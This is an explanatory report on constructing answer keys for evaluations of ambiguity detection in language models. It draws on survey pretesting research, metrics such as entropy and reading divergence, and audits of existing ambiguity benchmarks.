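# Building evaluations of ambiguity detection with survey pretesting methods

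## Ambiguous questions and how survey researchers find them

A question is ambiguous when competent people can take it to mean different things in the same context. Evaluations of ambiguity detection test whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, identifies such questions. Each evaluation needs test questions and an answer key that marks which are ambiguous. Survey researchers have worked on a closely related problem since the 1930s, because they can't compare answers from people who understood the question differently. In pretesting, they find out how people understand and answer a question before using it in a survey.

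Suppose a user gives an assistant a calendar file on the morning of Thursday 12 March and asks, "How many meetings did Ana attend last week?" "Last week" can mean the previous Monday to Sunday, which is 2 to 8 March, or the past seven days, which is 5 to 11 March. The file shows Ana in two meetings on Tuesday 3 March, one on Friday 6 March and three on Monday 9 March, and in no others. The answer is therefore three for the calendar week and four for the past seven days. A reading is an interpretation that a competent person gives to the question in its context. An item is the question together with its calendar file.

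People do interpret this phrase differently. Rothgeb (2007), in *ACS Labor Force Questions*, reported on 40 interviews that tested a US Census Bureau question about whether a person had worked for pay "last week". The Bureau meant the previous Sunday-to-Saturday week. Nine participants took it that way, 15 said Monday to Friday, 11 said the seven days before the interview, and 7 gave some other period (the total is 42 because some people gave two readings). The participants were recruited volunteers, not a random sample, so these shares can't be generalized to the public. The topic probably affected the answers too, since most of the Monday-to-Friday group worked on those days or lived with someone who did. Even so, the readings varied widely for such a plain phrase, and others are possible. The answer options in one survey dataset from the World Bank distinguish the past 7 days, called "this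 week", from "last week (between 14 to 7 days ago)", a period that would give Ana two meetings.

A survey can define "last week" for its respondents. In the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Questionnaire Public Report* (2012), the interviewer's script explains, before any question about work, that the phrase means a particular Sunday-to-Saturday week. Rothgeb recommended a similar instruction for the Census Bureau's form, but the survey's sponsor rejected it for lack of space.

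### What the answer key has to contain

In the simplest detection evaluation, the model labels each item as ambiguous or not. In a more demanding one, it lists the possible readings. An evaluator can also give the model a user's request without mentioning ambiguity, then check whether it asks a clarifying question ("Do you mean Monday to Sunday, or the past seven days?") when it needs one and otherwise answers.

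The key needs different information for each of these tasks. For verdicts, it needs a label or a grade for every item, as well as control items, which people in a test have all read the same way, so that the evaluator can count false alarms (reports of ambiguity where there is none). For lists, it needs every reading that people hold, or a model will lose credit for naming a real reading that the key lacks. For clarifying questions, the evaluator also has to know whether the readings lead to different answers. If Ana's only meeting had been the one on Friday 6 March, the answer would be one meeting whether the user meant the calendar week or the past seven days, and asking which they meant would waste their time.

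Item writers are not a reliable source for a key to which items are ambiguous, because a writer who has one reading in mind often misses the others. *Improving Survey Quality Through Pretesting* (DeMaio, Rothgeb and Hess, 1998) describes a disability question that designers proposed for the rehearsal of the 2000 US census. It asked whether a person had difficulty with activities including "see (with glasses)". The designers meant trouble seeing even with glasses on. Some people wondered whether it meant having trouble seeing and therefore needing glasses, and many glasses wearers wrongly reported a difficulty. The designers had no reason to suspect this until researchers interviewed people about the question.

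The people who answer a question are not much better at noticing that it is ambiguous. Cannell, Oksenberg and colleagues (1989) explain in *New Techniques for Pretesting Survey Questions* that a person assumes their own understanding is the intended one, answers comfortably, and gives no sign that anything is wrong. Their example is "doctor", which some people take to include chiropractors and others take to mean physicians only. Asking people outright for flaws doesn't help much either. Caspar, Peytcheva and colleagues (2016), in *Pretesting*, describe a study in which researchers planted obvious errors in a short questionnaire and told people to be critical. A third of them noticed a missing answer option, and almost nobody commented on the questions that asked two things at once. Those flaws were not exactly ambiguities, but someone who overlooks a missing option seems unlikely to notice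 that a question has a second reading.

People tend to voice doubts about a question only when someone prompts them. Rothgeb's interviewers asked 21 people a question about being "temporarily absent" from a job. Most just answered. After the interviewers had them paraphrase the question and talk it over, five changed their answer from no to yes. For an evaluator, this suggests collecting several people's interpretations of each item and then deciding whether it is ambiguous, instead of asking people to vote on its ambiguity.

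### Ambiguity and its neighbours

A question can be ambiguous because of a word or phrase, such as "last week", or because of its grammar. *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (Martin, 2006) gives the example of a census instruction to include "People living here most of the time while working". "Most of the time" may refer to all of a person's time or only to the time they spend working. Other properties of a question can also make people's answers differ, and an evaluator who mistakes them for ambiguity will produce an answer key that labels something other than ambiguity.

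A word is vague when people share its meaning but disagree about where it stops applying. For example, people know what a meeting is but may disagree about whether a five-minute chat that Ana put in her calendar counts as one. Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues (2006), in *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors*, distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. In their account, "residence" is ambiguous because it has more than one sense, such as a person's home and a person's permanent address. When they asked 60 people about "disability", 95 percent agreed that most deaf people are disabled, but only 48 percent agreed that most alcoholics are. This looks like vagueness, because people agreed about a central case and split over a borderline one. The distinction is not always clear, though, since someone who leaves alcoholics out may be drawing the boundary in a different place or using a different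 sense of the word.

Underspecification is a missing detail. "Move Ana's Tuesday meeting to another day" has one reading, but nobody can tell which day the user wants. A good assistant might well ask a clarifying question here too, so counting clarifying questions alone doesn't show whether a model has noticed two readings or a missing detail.

A question can also have one intended meaning and still be hard to answer. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) cites a question that asked people what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes. Very few knew what "proportion" meant, and only 1 of 246 knew how to work it out. Their wrong answers came from a lack of vocabulary and arithmetic, so rewording the question to rule out a second reading would not have helped.

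People can also answer differently because their opinions differ. Two people can read "Does Ana attend too many meetings?" the same way, look at the same calendar, and disagree. Kalton and Schuman distinguish factual questions from others. A factual question has a true answer that someone could, at least in theory, establish from another source, while a question of opinion has no such answer. The calendar item is factual once someone has settled how to read it.

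### Where ambiguity enters an answer

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps. A person understands the question (comprehension), recalls the relevant facts (retrieval), makes any judgment the question calls for (judgment) and selects an answer (response). The psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out these steps in 1984, in one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues.

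His example was a question about whether someone had seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people may think this means the current calendar week and the one before it, while others may think it means the period that began two weeks ago to the day. This is an error of comprehension, nearly the same one as in the calendar item. A person who understands the period correctly can still make a mistake later. They may remember two similar visits as one, which is a failure of retrieval. They may recall a visit but misjudge whether it fell within the period. Or they may know the answer but leave something out to avoid embarrassment.

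Ambiguity arises at the comprehension step, and errors at later steps can hide it. One person might read "last week" as the past seven days but overlook one of Ana's three meetings on Monday 9 March, and so answer three. Another might read it as Monday to Sunday, count correctly, and also answer three. An evaluator who saw only the answers would conclude that both had interpreted the question the same way.

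The four steps are better for sorting errors than for describing how people think. Tourangeau himself noted that people do not always take them in order, and Martin pointed out two decades later that little research had shown respondents going through them at all. Sorting errors is enough for this report. An evaluator who wants to know how respondents interpret a question has to examine comprehension separately from the final answer, which survey pretests did not do for a long time.

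### How pretesting arose

Polling organisations were testing their questions by 1940, according to *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004). For decades the usual pretest was a small trial run of the survey. Each interviewer gave the questionnaire to a handful of people and then described what had gone badly. Researchers might also tally the answers. One leading expert thought 12 to 25 cases would usually reveal the major difficulties, and another thought it would take 20 to 50. Presser and colleagues knew of no scientific evidence for these claims.

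A rehearsal of this kind catches visible trouble, such as a refusal, a "don't know" or an awkward pause. A misreading that produces a sensible answer goes unnoticed, because interviewers usually did not tell people they were in a test and so could not ask what they had understood. Some misreadings are harder to catch than others. *The Role of Respondent Comprehension and Interviewer Knowledge in CPS Labor Force Classification* (Campanelli, Rothgeb and Martin, 2005) compares two ways of misreading "work". The interviewer can correct someone who reads it too broadly and mentions volunteering by asking whether any of it was paid. But if a mother reads it too narrowly and leaves out the lawn her teenage son mowed for money, the interviewer never hears about it.

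The survey researcher William Belson looked for silent misreadings in London in the mid-1960s. The day after an ordinary interview, a different interviewer reminded each person of a question and their answer, and asked, "exactly what did you think the question meant?" The interviewer then had the person work through the answer again aloud, and followed up with probes (questions about how someone understood an item). Belson wrote separate probes for each of the seven questions to test hunches about what was wrong with it. Six interviewers recorded 265 of these sessions, and four analysts coded the tapes.

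In 1981 Belson reported that people frequently misunderstood even familiar words such as "you" and "children". Kalton and Schuman describe a similar result from research on television viewing by Belson and a colleague. Many people who were asked about advertisements "on a weekday evening" took "weekday" to mean any day of the week, or any day except Sunday.

Belson's method assumed that people could reconstruct what they had been thinking a day earlier. Presser and colleagues consider that assumption inconsistent with later research on such reports, so his exact counts deserve some caution. His general finding has held up better. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (Schober, 2018) describes two studies in which researchers showed people standard definitions after they had answered a survey. Even "Have you smoked more than 100 cigarettes?" had meant very different things to different people.

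Belson's interviews had little effect on how others pretested, possibly because they took so much labour. Pretesting changed in the 1980s, when survey researchers and cognitive psychologists began to work together. In 1985 the US National Center for Health Statistics set up the first "cognitive laboratory", where staff could routinely ask people how they understood a draft question, and other agencies soon set up their own.

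### The methods and what each one observes

Researchers now choose among several methods, which differ mainly in what they observe.

| Method | What researchers do | What they observe |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Experienced methodologists read a draft and note likely problems. | Experts' predictions |
| Question appraisal checklist | A reviewer goes through a fixed list of possible wording problems, such as the QAS-99, and marks each one present or absent. | Features of the wording that could cause trouble |
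| Cognitive interview | An interviewer has a person answer a draft question and report what they took it to mean, by thinking aloud or by answering probes. | A few people's readings, in their own words |
| Web probing | An online questionnaire includes probes about how people understood a question. | Many people's readings, in less depth |
| Vignette | Researchers describe a situation with known facts and ask people how the question's terms apply to it. | Which cases people include and exclude |
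| Split-ballot experiment | Researchers randomly assign people different wordings of a question. | Differences in answers between wordings |
| Behaviour coding | Coders go through interviews and mark events such as a misread question or a request for clarification. | Visible trouble between interviewer and respondent |

Expert review and checklists are cheap because they need no respondents, and an expert might well flag "last week" on sight. But the expert can't establish whether anybody really takes it to mean 7 to 14 days ago. A cognitive interviewer can find out by asking. *Cognitive interviewing methodology in the development of a pediatric item bank* includes the probe "When you see 'the last 7 days', what days did you include?" This probe would be worth asking about Ana too, because the seven-day reading leaves open whether today counts.

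Cognitive interviews typically involve 20 people or fewer, as DeMaio and colleagues note, and researchers choose those people deliberately rather than at random. The interviews reveal different readings of a question, but not how common each one is. Scanlon (2017) describes targeted web probes as a way to find this out. Researchers can use them with a statistical sample to learn how common the readings from the interviews are in a population, and whether some groups favour one of them.

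A vignette can show indirectly how people interpret a question. For example, researchers might tell respondents that today is Thursday 12 March and that Ana attended a meeting on Monday 9 March, then ask whether she attended one last week. Respondents who say yes are probably thinking of the past seven days, and those who say no are probably thinking of the previous calendar week. Campanelli and colleagues used vignettes to test how respondents understood "work". Nearly 40 percent would have counted unpaid volunteering, which the official definition excludes, and on several other vignettes between 36 and 50 percent left out activities that it includes.

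Behaviour coding, like the old dress rehearsal pretest, misses people who misread a question but answer it smoothly, because they show no sign of trouble for the coder to record. It also requires an interviewer, and a written request to an assistant does not involve one. The nearest equivalent would be to count how often people respond with a question of their own before they answer.

Split-ballot experiments can reveal large effects of wording. Martin describes a well-known one in which researchers asked some Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "forbid" them. Support for free speech was more than 20 percentage points higher with "forbid". An evaluator could test the calendar item the same way, giving half the participants "last week" and the other half "from Monday 2 March to Sunday 8 March". A difference in the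 counts would show that the wording matters, but the evaluator would still have to ask participants which days they had in mind.

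## Deciding what counts as ambiguous and how to grade it

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 people which days they have in mind when they read the calendar item. Sixty say the previous Monday to Sunday, 30 say the past seven days, and 10 say the previous working days, Monday to Friday. How ambiguous the item is depends on which people the evaluator asked, whether Monday to Sunday and Monday to Friday count as two readings or one, and whether it matters that both give the same count for Ana. An evaluator who makes these decisions after seeing the results can make a borderline item look either clear or ambiguous, so it is better to make them before writing any items.

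### Whose readings count

Whether a question is ambiguous depends on who reads it and in what context. Rothgeb's participants probably drew on their own working weeks, so night-shift nurses might well have divided differently. Participants should therefore resemble the assistant's users and see whatever the assistant sees, including the date and the calendar file.

Another difference from surveys is that an assistant interprets a user's question, while survey respondents interpret a researcher's. Ideally the evaluator would know what users mean when they type the question, which may differ from how they would interpret it if someone else typed it. Asking people "If you had typed this, which days would you have meant?" probably gets closer to that meaning than asking what the user meant.

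Context can create an ambiguity or remove it. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) contains ambiguous questions about databases, such as "What activities does each gym offer?" This can be a request for each gym's own list or for the activities that all the gyms share. It is ambiguous only because some classes in the database, such as yoga, appear at more than one gym. The researchers had to generate databases that kept their questions ambiguous, since most existing ones did not. A label therefore applies to the question and its context together, and an evaluator who changes the calendar file has to check the label again.

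Disagreement among readers is different from the risk that a reader misunderstands. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), a paper on communication between language models, points out that a recipient may resolve an ambiguous message consistently and may misread one that looks clear. If every user meant a week from Sunday to Saturday and every reader assumed Monday to Sunday, all the readers would misunderstand the question even though they agreed with each other.

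To measure misunderstanding, an evaluator has to know what the speaker meant. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) uses the parlour game Dixit, in which a storyteller gives a clue to one picture card among several and scores only if some but not all of the other players pick it. The storyteller's card is therefore the known intention. One storyteller's clue, "Let it go", led three of four players to the right card. Nobody really sent the question about Ana, so it has no intended reading, and the evaluator has to use the distribution of people's readings instead.

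Some readings should be left out of that distribution. Garner explains in *Ambiguity in Law* that the usual legal test is whether a text has more than one reasonable interpretation, and disagreement alone does not establish that. Someone who skims the calendar item and thinks it is about next week has misread it. An evaluator might count a reading only if at least two people give it independently and can explain it.

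### How finely to separate readings

People describe the same reading in different words, so someone has to group their descriptions. One workable test is whether two descriptions would give the same answer for any calendar, on any day the user might ask. "Monday to Sunday" and "Monday to Friday" are different readings, even though Ana had no weekend meetings, because a Saturday meeting would fall within only the first.

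The grade depends on how the evaluator groups the readings. Two readings picked at random from Rothgeb's four groups would differ about 75 percent of the time. If the evaluator merged Sunday to Saturday and Monday to Friday into "the previous calendar week", the figure would drop to 59 percent, even though the readings themselves were the same. Splitting groups always raises the figure or leaves it unchanged, so grades are comparable only between items grouped by the same rule.

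In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose that two answers to a factual question belong to one interpretation if a single response could include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. They therefore merge the items of a list, such as the places where a film crew worked, and answers at different levels of detail, such as the peak, the state and the country where the oldest bristlecone pine stands. They also merge different aspects of one thing, such as the band and the vocalist for "Who sings A Crazy Little Thing Called Love?" This last kind of merger is more debatable, because a quizmaster may accept only one of the two answers, and someone who asks the question may want only one.

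### Turning shares into a grade

Once the evaluator has grouped the readings, each has a share p, the proportion of people who hold it. The simplest grade is the share of the most common reading, which is 0.60 for the calendar item. A lower share means more ambiguity. This grade is easy to explain, but it doesn't reflect how the other 40 percent of people divide among the remaining readings.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, uses all the shares and is measured in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which reading a random person holds. For the calendar item, it is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.30 bits.

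Reading divergence is the probability that two randomly chosen people read the item differently. Both hold the Monday-to-Sunday reading with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both hold the seven-day reading with probability 0.09, and both hold the working-days reading with probability 0.01. They agree with probability 0.46, so they differ with probability 0.54. The general formula is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of people who hold each reading.

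These are standard measures that go by various names. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to score how ambiguous a question is, and lists Gini impurity (the same as reading divergence) and the variation ratio (one minus the dominant share) as alternatives. The table compares the three grades on the calendar item and two other invented distributions.

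| Grade | Formula | 60/30/10 | 50/50 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dominant reading | largest p | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.30 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Reading divergence | 1 − Σp² | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The grades can rank items differently. An even split between two readings is more ambiguous than the calendar item by dominant share, but less ambiguous by entropy and reading divergence, because the calendar item has a third reading. Entropy depends more on rare readings. If the 10 percent who chose working days were split evenly between two different readings, entropy would rise by 0.10 bits and reading divergence by only 0.005. Small samples give poor estimates of how common rare readings are, which is a reason to prefer reading divergence as the main grade. Reading divergence is also easier to explain. Whichever grade the evaluator picks,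 the answer key should include the shares so that readers can calculate the other grades.

In a small sample, 1 − Σp² is slightly too low because it includes the chance of drawing the same person twice. Counting only pairs of different people avoids this. If ten people split six, three and one, they form 45 pairs, and 27 of them disagree, which gives 0.60 instead of 0.54. With 100 people, the correction is less than 0.01.

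*The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered* (Poesio and Artstein, 2005) uses a more general version of this count, in which each pair of categories j and k has a distance dⱼₖ. For shares, the formula becomes Σ pⱼ pₖ dⱼₖ, summed over every ordered pair. If the distance between any two different readings is 1, the result is reading divergence. An evaluator can set smaller distances for readings that barely differ.

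### Noticed and unnoticed ambiguity

Asking people to rate how ambiguous an item is, say from 1 to 5, and taking the mean measures only the ambiguity they notice, though it would take less work.

Poesio and Artstein saw both kinds when they had 18 students mark what the pronouns in a dialogue referred to. A speaker planning freight trains talks about sending an engine off with a boxcar and adds, "while it's there it should pick up the tanker". Nine students marked the first "it" as ambiguous between the engine and the boxcar. Of the others, six chose the engine and three chose the boxcar, with no sign that they had seen an alternative. A yes-or-no vote on ambiguity would have been a tie, and it wouldn't have shown that the students who voted no disagreed about what "it" meant. Other expressions drew fewer votes. In the first half of the dialogue, 15 expressions were marked as ambiguous by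 at least one student, but on average by fewer than four of the 18.

People also misjudge how many others agree with them. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asked roughly 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and had them guess how many people in 100 would give the same answer. For most questions they guessed about two thirds regardless of the true figure, even when almost nobody agreed with them. They repeated their own answer 88 percent of the time when a question came up again, so they were not answering at random. The researchers then grouped people by their answers and estimated the chance that two random people share a concept (Σp²), which ranged from 14 to 70 percent for animals and from 13 to 33 percent for politicians. These percentages describe similarity judgments and don't apply to how people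 interpret a question. But people are probably overconfident about their interpretations too, and someone who assumes that most people agree with them will rate an item as clear.

Legal scholars have met the same problem. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani asked whether calling a statute ambiguous means that one reader is unsure of it or that readers as a group would disagree, "however certain each of them may be individually" (abstract reprinted in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, 2010). They tested nearly 1,000 law students. According to an earlier abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, the students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers when they were asked whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, but not when they were asked whether ordinary readers would read the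 text the same way. The second question may be better if an evaluator has to use ratings, but people would still be guessing about others.

Showing people the possible readings and asking which are plausible overcounts ambiguity. In an experiment in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), annotators accepted true interpretations of ambiguous sentences 96.7 percent of the time, but they also accepted a deliberately wrong one 46.7 percent of the time. People evidently accept readings they would not have thought of, and some that hardly anyone would hold, so an answer key that listed every reading they accept would be too long.

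It is safer to ask each person what they took the item to mean, and only then whether they see another possibility. When someone is torn between readings, the evaluator can split that person's vote equally among them. For the "it" in the train dialogue, this gives the engine 10.5 of 18 votes and the boxcar 7.5, for a reading divergence of 0.49. The share of people who mention a second reading unprompted is worth recording separately because it measures how noticeable the ambiguity is.

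Some published grades combine the two kinds. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) graded street images using annotators' answers (yes, no or can't tell) to whether an object was a person. If y is the share of yes among the definite answers and u is the share of can't tell among all answers, their grade is 1 − (1 − u) × 2|y − ½|. Six yes, two no and two can't tell gives 0.6, and so does seven yes and three no with nobody unsure. These cases differ for an answer key because in the second nobody has noticed a problem.

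### Whether the readings have to change the answer

The grades so far are not based on Ana's actual meetings. The first and third readings both give three meetings, because she had none at the weekend, and the second gives four. So 70 percent of people would expect the answer three and 30 percent would expect four. The same formula gives 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42 over answers, compared with 0.54 over readings, and entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.88 bits.

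Whether the answers conflict also depends on the day the user asks. If the user asked on the morning of Monday 9 March, the past seven days would run from 2 to 8 March, the same dates as the previous Monday-to-Sunday week, so all three readings would give three meetings. If people kept the same readings, reading divergence would still be 0.54, but divergence over answers would be zero. A day later, the past seven days would run from 3 to 9 March and include six meetings, so the answers would conflict again.

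Lee and colleagues would leave out the Monday item, because they call a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state, and only one of these is right for the person asking. People may answer "Where is the Colosseum?" with Rome, Italy or Europe, but the question is not ambiguous under this definition because all three answers are true together. When building their QUIREQA dataset, the researchers dropped questions whose interpretations all had the same answers, reasoning that a system can simply answer those. Saparina and Lapata likewise require that at least two readings of a question produce different results from the database.

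There is a strong practical case for this criterion, since a user who asks where the Colosseum is doesn't want to be asked whether they mean the city or the country. The criterion also prevents an evaluator from mistaking varied answers for varied readings. Almost everyone would answer "How should I organize my desk?" with a different suggestion, so divergence over the suggestions would be close to 1, even though everyone understands the question the same way. Measuring divergence over answers makes sense only when each reading has one correct answer, as in the calendar item.

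Nahum and colleagues argue against requiring that different readings give conflicting answers. Their example is "What is the tallest building in the world?", which may have the same answer whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They call this latent ambiguity, because it can surface later in the conversation. The calendar item can also be ambiguous in this way. Suppose Ana had one meeting on each of Tuesday 3, Friday 6 and Monday 9 March. On Thursday 12 March, the answer is two for both the previous calendar week and the past seven days, but they are not the same two meetings. If the user then asks who was there, an assistant that has chosen the wrong reading will give the wrong names.

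Their other objection is that answers are an unreliable guide to readings. Entropy over answers equals entropy over readings when every reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share it, so the answers add nothing. When readings do share an answer, entropy over answers misses some of the ambiguity. A language model that supplies the answers may also mistakenly give one guess for several readings, or several answers for one. Nahum and colleagues compared the two approaches on three benchmarks, using a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Detecting ambiguity from interpretations alone scored 63.3 on average, against 60.9 for the best method that used answers. Both scores are weak and the difference is small, and on one benchmark the best methods of each kind scored almost the same. The objection about mistakes also matters little for the calendar item, since the evaluator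 can count the meetings under each reading without a model.

An evaluator can record both grades instead of choosing a single definition. Reading divergence suits a test in which the model says whether an item is ambiguous or lists its readings. On such a test, a model that lists all three readings of the Monday item is correct. Divergence over answers suits a test of clarifying questions, in which the model should just answer "three" to the same item. If the test continues into follow-up questions, the evaluator should still mark items with latent ambiguity. The grade over answers applies only to one file on one day, and it can also vary by respondent. On Schober's question about having smoked more than 100 cigarettes, a lifelong heavy smoker says yes under any reading, but the answer of someone who has only ever taken a few puffs at parties may depend on what counts as smoking a cigarette.

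### Rare readings with a high cost

Both kinds of divergence weight every disagreement equally, however serious it is. Suppose a user writes, "Delete Ana's weekly meeting." Perhaps 95 percent of people would mean the whole series and 5 percent only this week's meeting. Divergence is 0.10 over both readings and results, far below the calendar item's. But if an assistant deletes the series when the user meant one meeting, it removes every future meeting and may send cancellations to everyone invited.

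In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) deal with this by estimating how much a question would improve the outcome. They criticise methods that ask questions only to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, because these ignore how bad a mistake would be. In a household planning task with simulated users, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

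An evaluator can use the same idea to compute a simple grade. For each action the assistant could take without asking, the evaluator multiplies the share of people who hold each reading by how badly the action would serve someone with that reading, then adds up the results. The grade is the lowest total among the actions.

Suppose a wrong count of Ana's meetings means a loss of 2 units for the user. Answering "three" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and answering "four" has an expected loss of 1.4, so the grade is the lower value, 0.6. For the deletion, suppose wrongly deleting the series means a loss of 100 units, and wrongly deleting a single meeting means a loss of 2, because the user has to ask again. Deleting the series has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and deleting one meeting has an expected loss of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the grade is 1.9. If answering a clarifying question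 means a loss of 1 unit for the user, the assistant should ask about the deletion and answer the question about Ana without asking. Ranking the two items by divergence would instead favor asking about Ana's meetings over asking about the deletion.

The penalties are guesses, and evaluators will differ on them, so this grade works better as a flag on particular items than as a replacement for the shares. Whether the user can correct a mistake also matters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brought no benefit when users could easily correct the assistant after it acted. A user can easily correct a wrong count, particularly if the assistant says which days it counted, but can't easily take back cancellations sent to a dozen people.

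A small sample may miss a rare reading. If 5 percent of people hold it, the chance that none of 20 participants will is 36 percent, and with 60 participants it is still about 5 percent. An expert reviewer may think of the reading anyway. If acting on the wrong reading would do real damage, the evaluator should add the rare reading to the key, note that nobody in the sample gave it, and look for it in a larger group.

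## Checking what existing ambiguity benchmarks measure

Reusing a published benchmark saves an evaluator the work of writing items, but it also means adopting the benchmark's answer key. Before relying on that key, the evaluator should find out who labelled the items, how often the labellers agreed, and how they chose the unambiguous items.

The best-known set of labels is AmbigNQ. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) built it from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, and found more than half of them ambiguous. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) sorts about 12,000 requests from seven older datasets into eight categories. For QUIREQA, Lee and colleagues relabelled 1,679 AmbigNQ questions and added queries from three other sources, 4,703 in all. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues, 2022) collects ambiguous questions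 about pictures, and *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) marks ambiguous sentences in summaries of meetings.

For *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) excluded AmbigNQ from their main data because its crowdworkers had used different thresholds for calling a question ambiguous.

| Dataset | Who labelled the items | Agreement on the labels | Where the unambiguous items came from |
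|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (Min and colleagues) | Crowdworkers, in two stages | Inconsistent, according to Huang and colleagues | Questions with only one answer |
| CLAMBER (Zhang and colleagues) | Makers of the older datasets, GPT-4 or the researchers, with five language experts checking | No figure; two authors judged 92.4% of a sample correct | Mostly AmbigNQ and Dolly, a set of instructions that people wrote for training models |
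| Visual questions (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues) | One crowdworker per question, then an author | 79.5% and 73.5% in two pilots | None included |
| Summary sentences (Koupaee and colleagues) | Two linguists, then two experts | Kappa about 0.40 before the experts' review, 0.73 after | Sentences in which the experts saw no ambiguity |
| QUIREQA (Lee and colleagues) | The authors | 88%, kappa 0.81, on 150 queries | Mostly AmbigNQ and Dolly |

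Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

### Several answers to one reading

Min and colleagues started from a Google set of questions that people often answered differently. Five people had answered each test question, and Min and colleagues calculated that any two of their answers matched only 49.2 percent of the time. The calculation compared the text of the answers, so "New York" and "New York City" would probably have counted as a mismatch. Min and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity and hired crowdworkers to resolve it. Some workers looked for every plausible answer and reworded the question to fit each one, and others then validated the results.

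This procedure suits a system that should return every answer. It is less suited to testing whether a model notices a second reading, because a worker who finds several answers in Wikipedia may have found several ways of answering the same question. To address this, Lee and colleagues audited the labels of 2,000 AmbigNQ questions. They dropped 321 questions whose answers change over time and checked whether the answers to the rest conflicted. They changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 from unambiguous to ambiguous.

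Lee and colleagues' final totals imply that AmbigNQ had called 605 of the 1,679 questions ambiguous. The researchers overturned 206 of those labels, about a third, so a model that applied their criterion perfectly would appear to miss 206 ambiguous questions if it were scored against the original labels. The disagreement is partly over definition, and some of the mergers behind it are debatable. The proportion may differ in the rest of AmbigNQ, because they tried to balance their classes and left out questions whose answers change. They also corrected wrong or outdated answers to 73 questions and added missing answers to 56, so an evaluator who asks a model to list readings can't assume AmbigNQ's lists are complete.

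When Zhang and colleagues took questions from AmbigNQ for CLAMBER, they used the same rule and counted questions with several answers as ambiguous, so CLAMBER probably contains many of the same doubtful items. It also includes requests such as "Give me some Mother's Day gift ideas", which it labels ambiguous because the user hasn't said what their mother likes. This request is only missing a detail. It could be used in a test of clarifying questions, but a model that reports a single reading is not wrong.

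Another 684 of CLAMBER's ambiguous items mention things that do not exist. One asks for the latitude of the habitat of "inyidiidae", an organism invented for an older dataset. A good assistant would say that it doesn't recognise the name. That is a useful ability to test, but it has little to do with choosing between readings.

The summary labels are similarly broad. Koupaee and colleagues call a summary sentence ambiguous if it has several correct interpretations that lead to opposite verdicts on whether it is faithful to its source. One of their examples is ambiguous in the usual sense. A news summary says that Angela Merkel spoke after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit", which may mean that Trump commented on both or that Brexit was a separate event. But they also count sentences that are hard to check for other reasons, such as one that adds a detail the reader has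 to infer. They labelled 131 of 770 sentences as ambiguous, and only 29 percent of those 131 belong to the category for meaning, which also includes vagueness and paraphrase.

### Agreement before and after discussion

The two kappas for the summary labels differ because the researchers measured them at different times. Two linguists first labelled each sentence using definitions of 16 types of ambiguity. Two experts then looked at both linguists' responses and made the final decision.

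Suppose each linguist marked 17 percent of the sentences as ambiguous, the proportion in the finished dataset. They would agree by chance on 72 percent of sentences, so a kappa of 0.40 would mean they agreed on about 83 percent. Most of that agreement would be on sentences they both considered clear. When one linguist marked a sentence as ambiguous, the other would have marked it too only about half the time, compared with about 78 percent of the time at a kappa of 0.73. Koupaee and colleagues take the rise in kappa as a sign of high-quality data, and the review may well have removed careless mistakes. But the experts had already seen the linguists' answers, so the lower kappa is a better guide to how often two new readers would agree.

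CLAMBER's experts also judged each item with its label in view and, if the label was "ambiguous", with a clarifying question. An expert who has just read "Are you referring to the Nile river or the board game?" is likely to accept that a question about the source of the Nile is ambiguous. An expert who sees "unambiguous" has little reason to look for a second reading. If the experts still disagreed after discussion, Zhang and colleagues discarded the item, which probably removed some of the borderline cases that a graded test needs. The paper's reported reliability of above 0.70 applies to ratings of model-written clarifying questions, not to the ambiguity labels.

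Two of QUIREQA's authors independently labelled 150 queries and agreed on 132. Fifty of the 150 were defective queries such as "what is the", which are easy to recognise. If the authors agreed on all 50, they agreed on 82 of the other 100. They had also written the definition they applied, so people who knew only the written guidelines might agree less.

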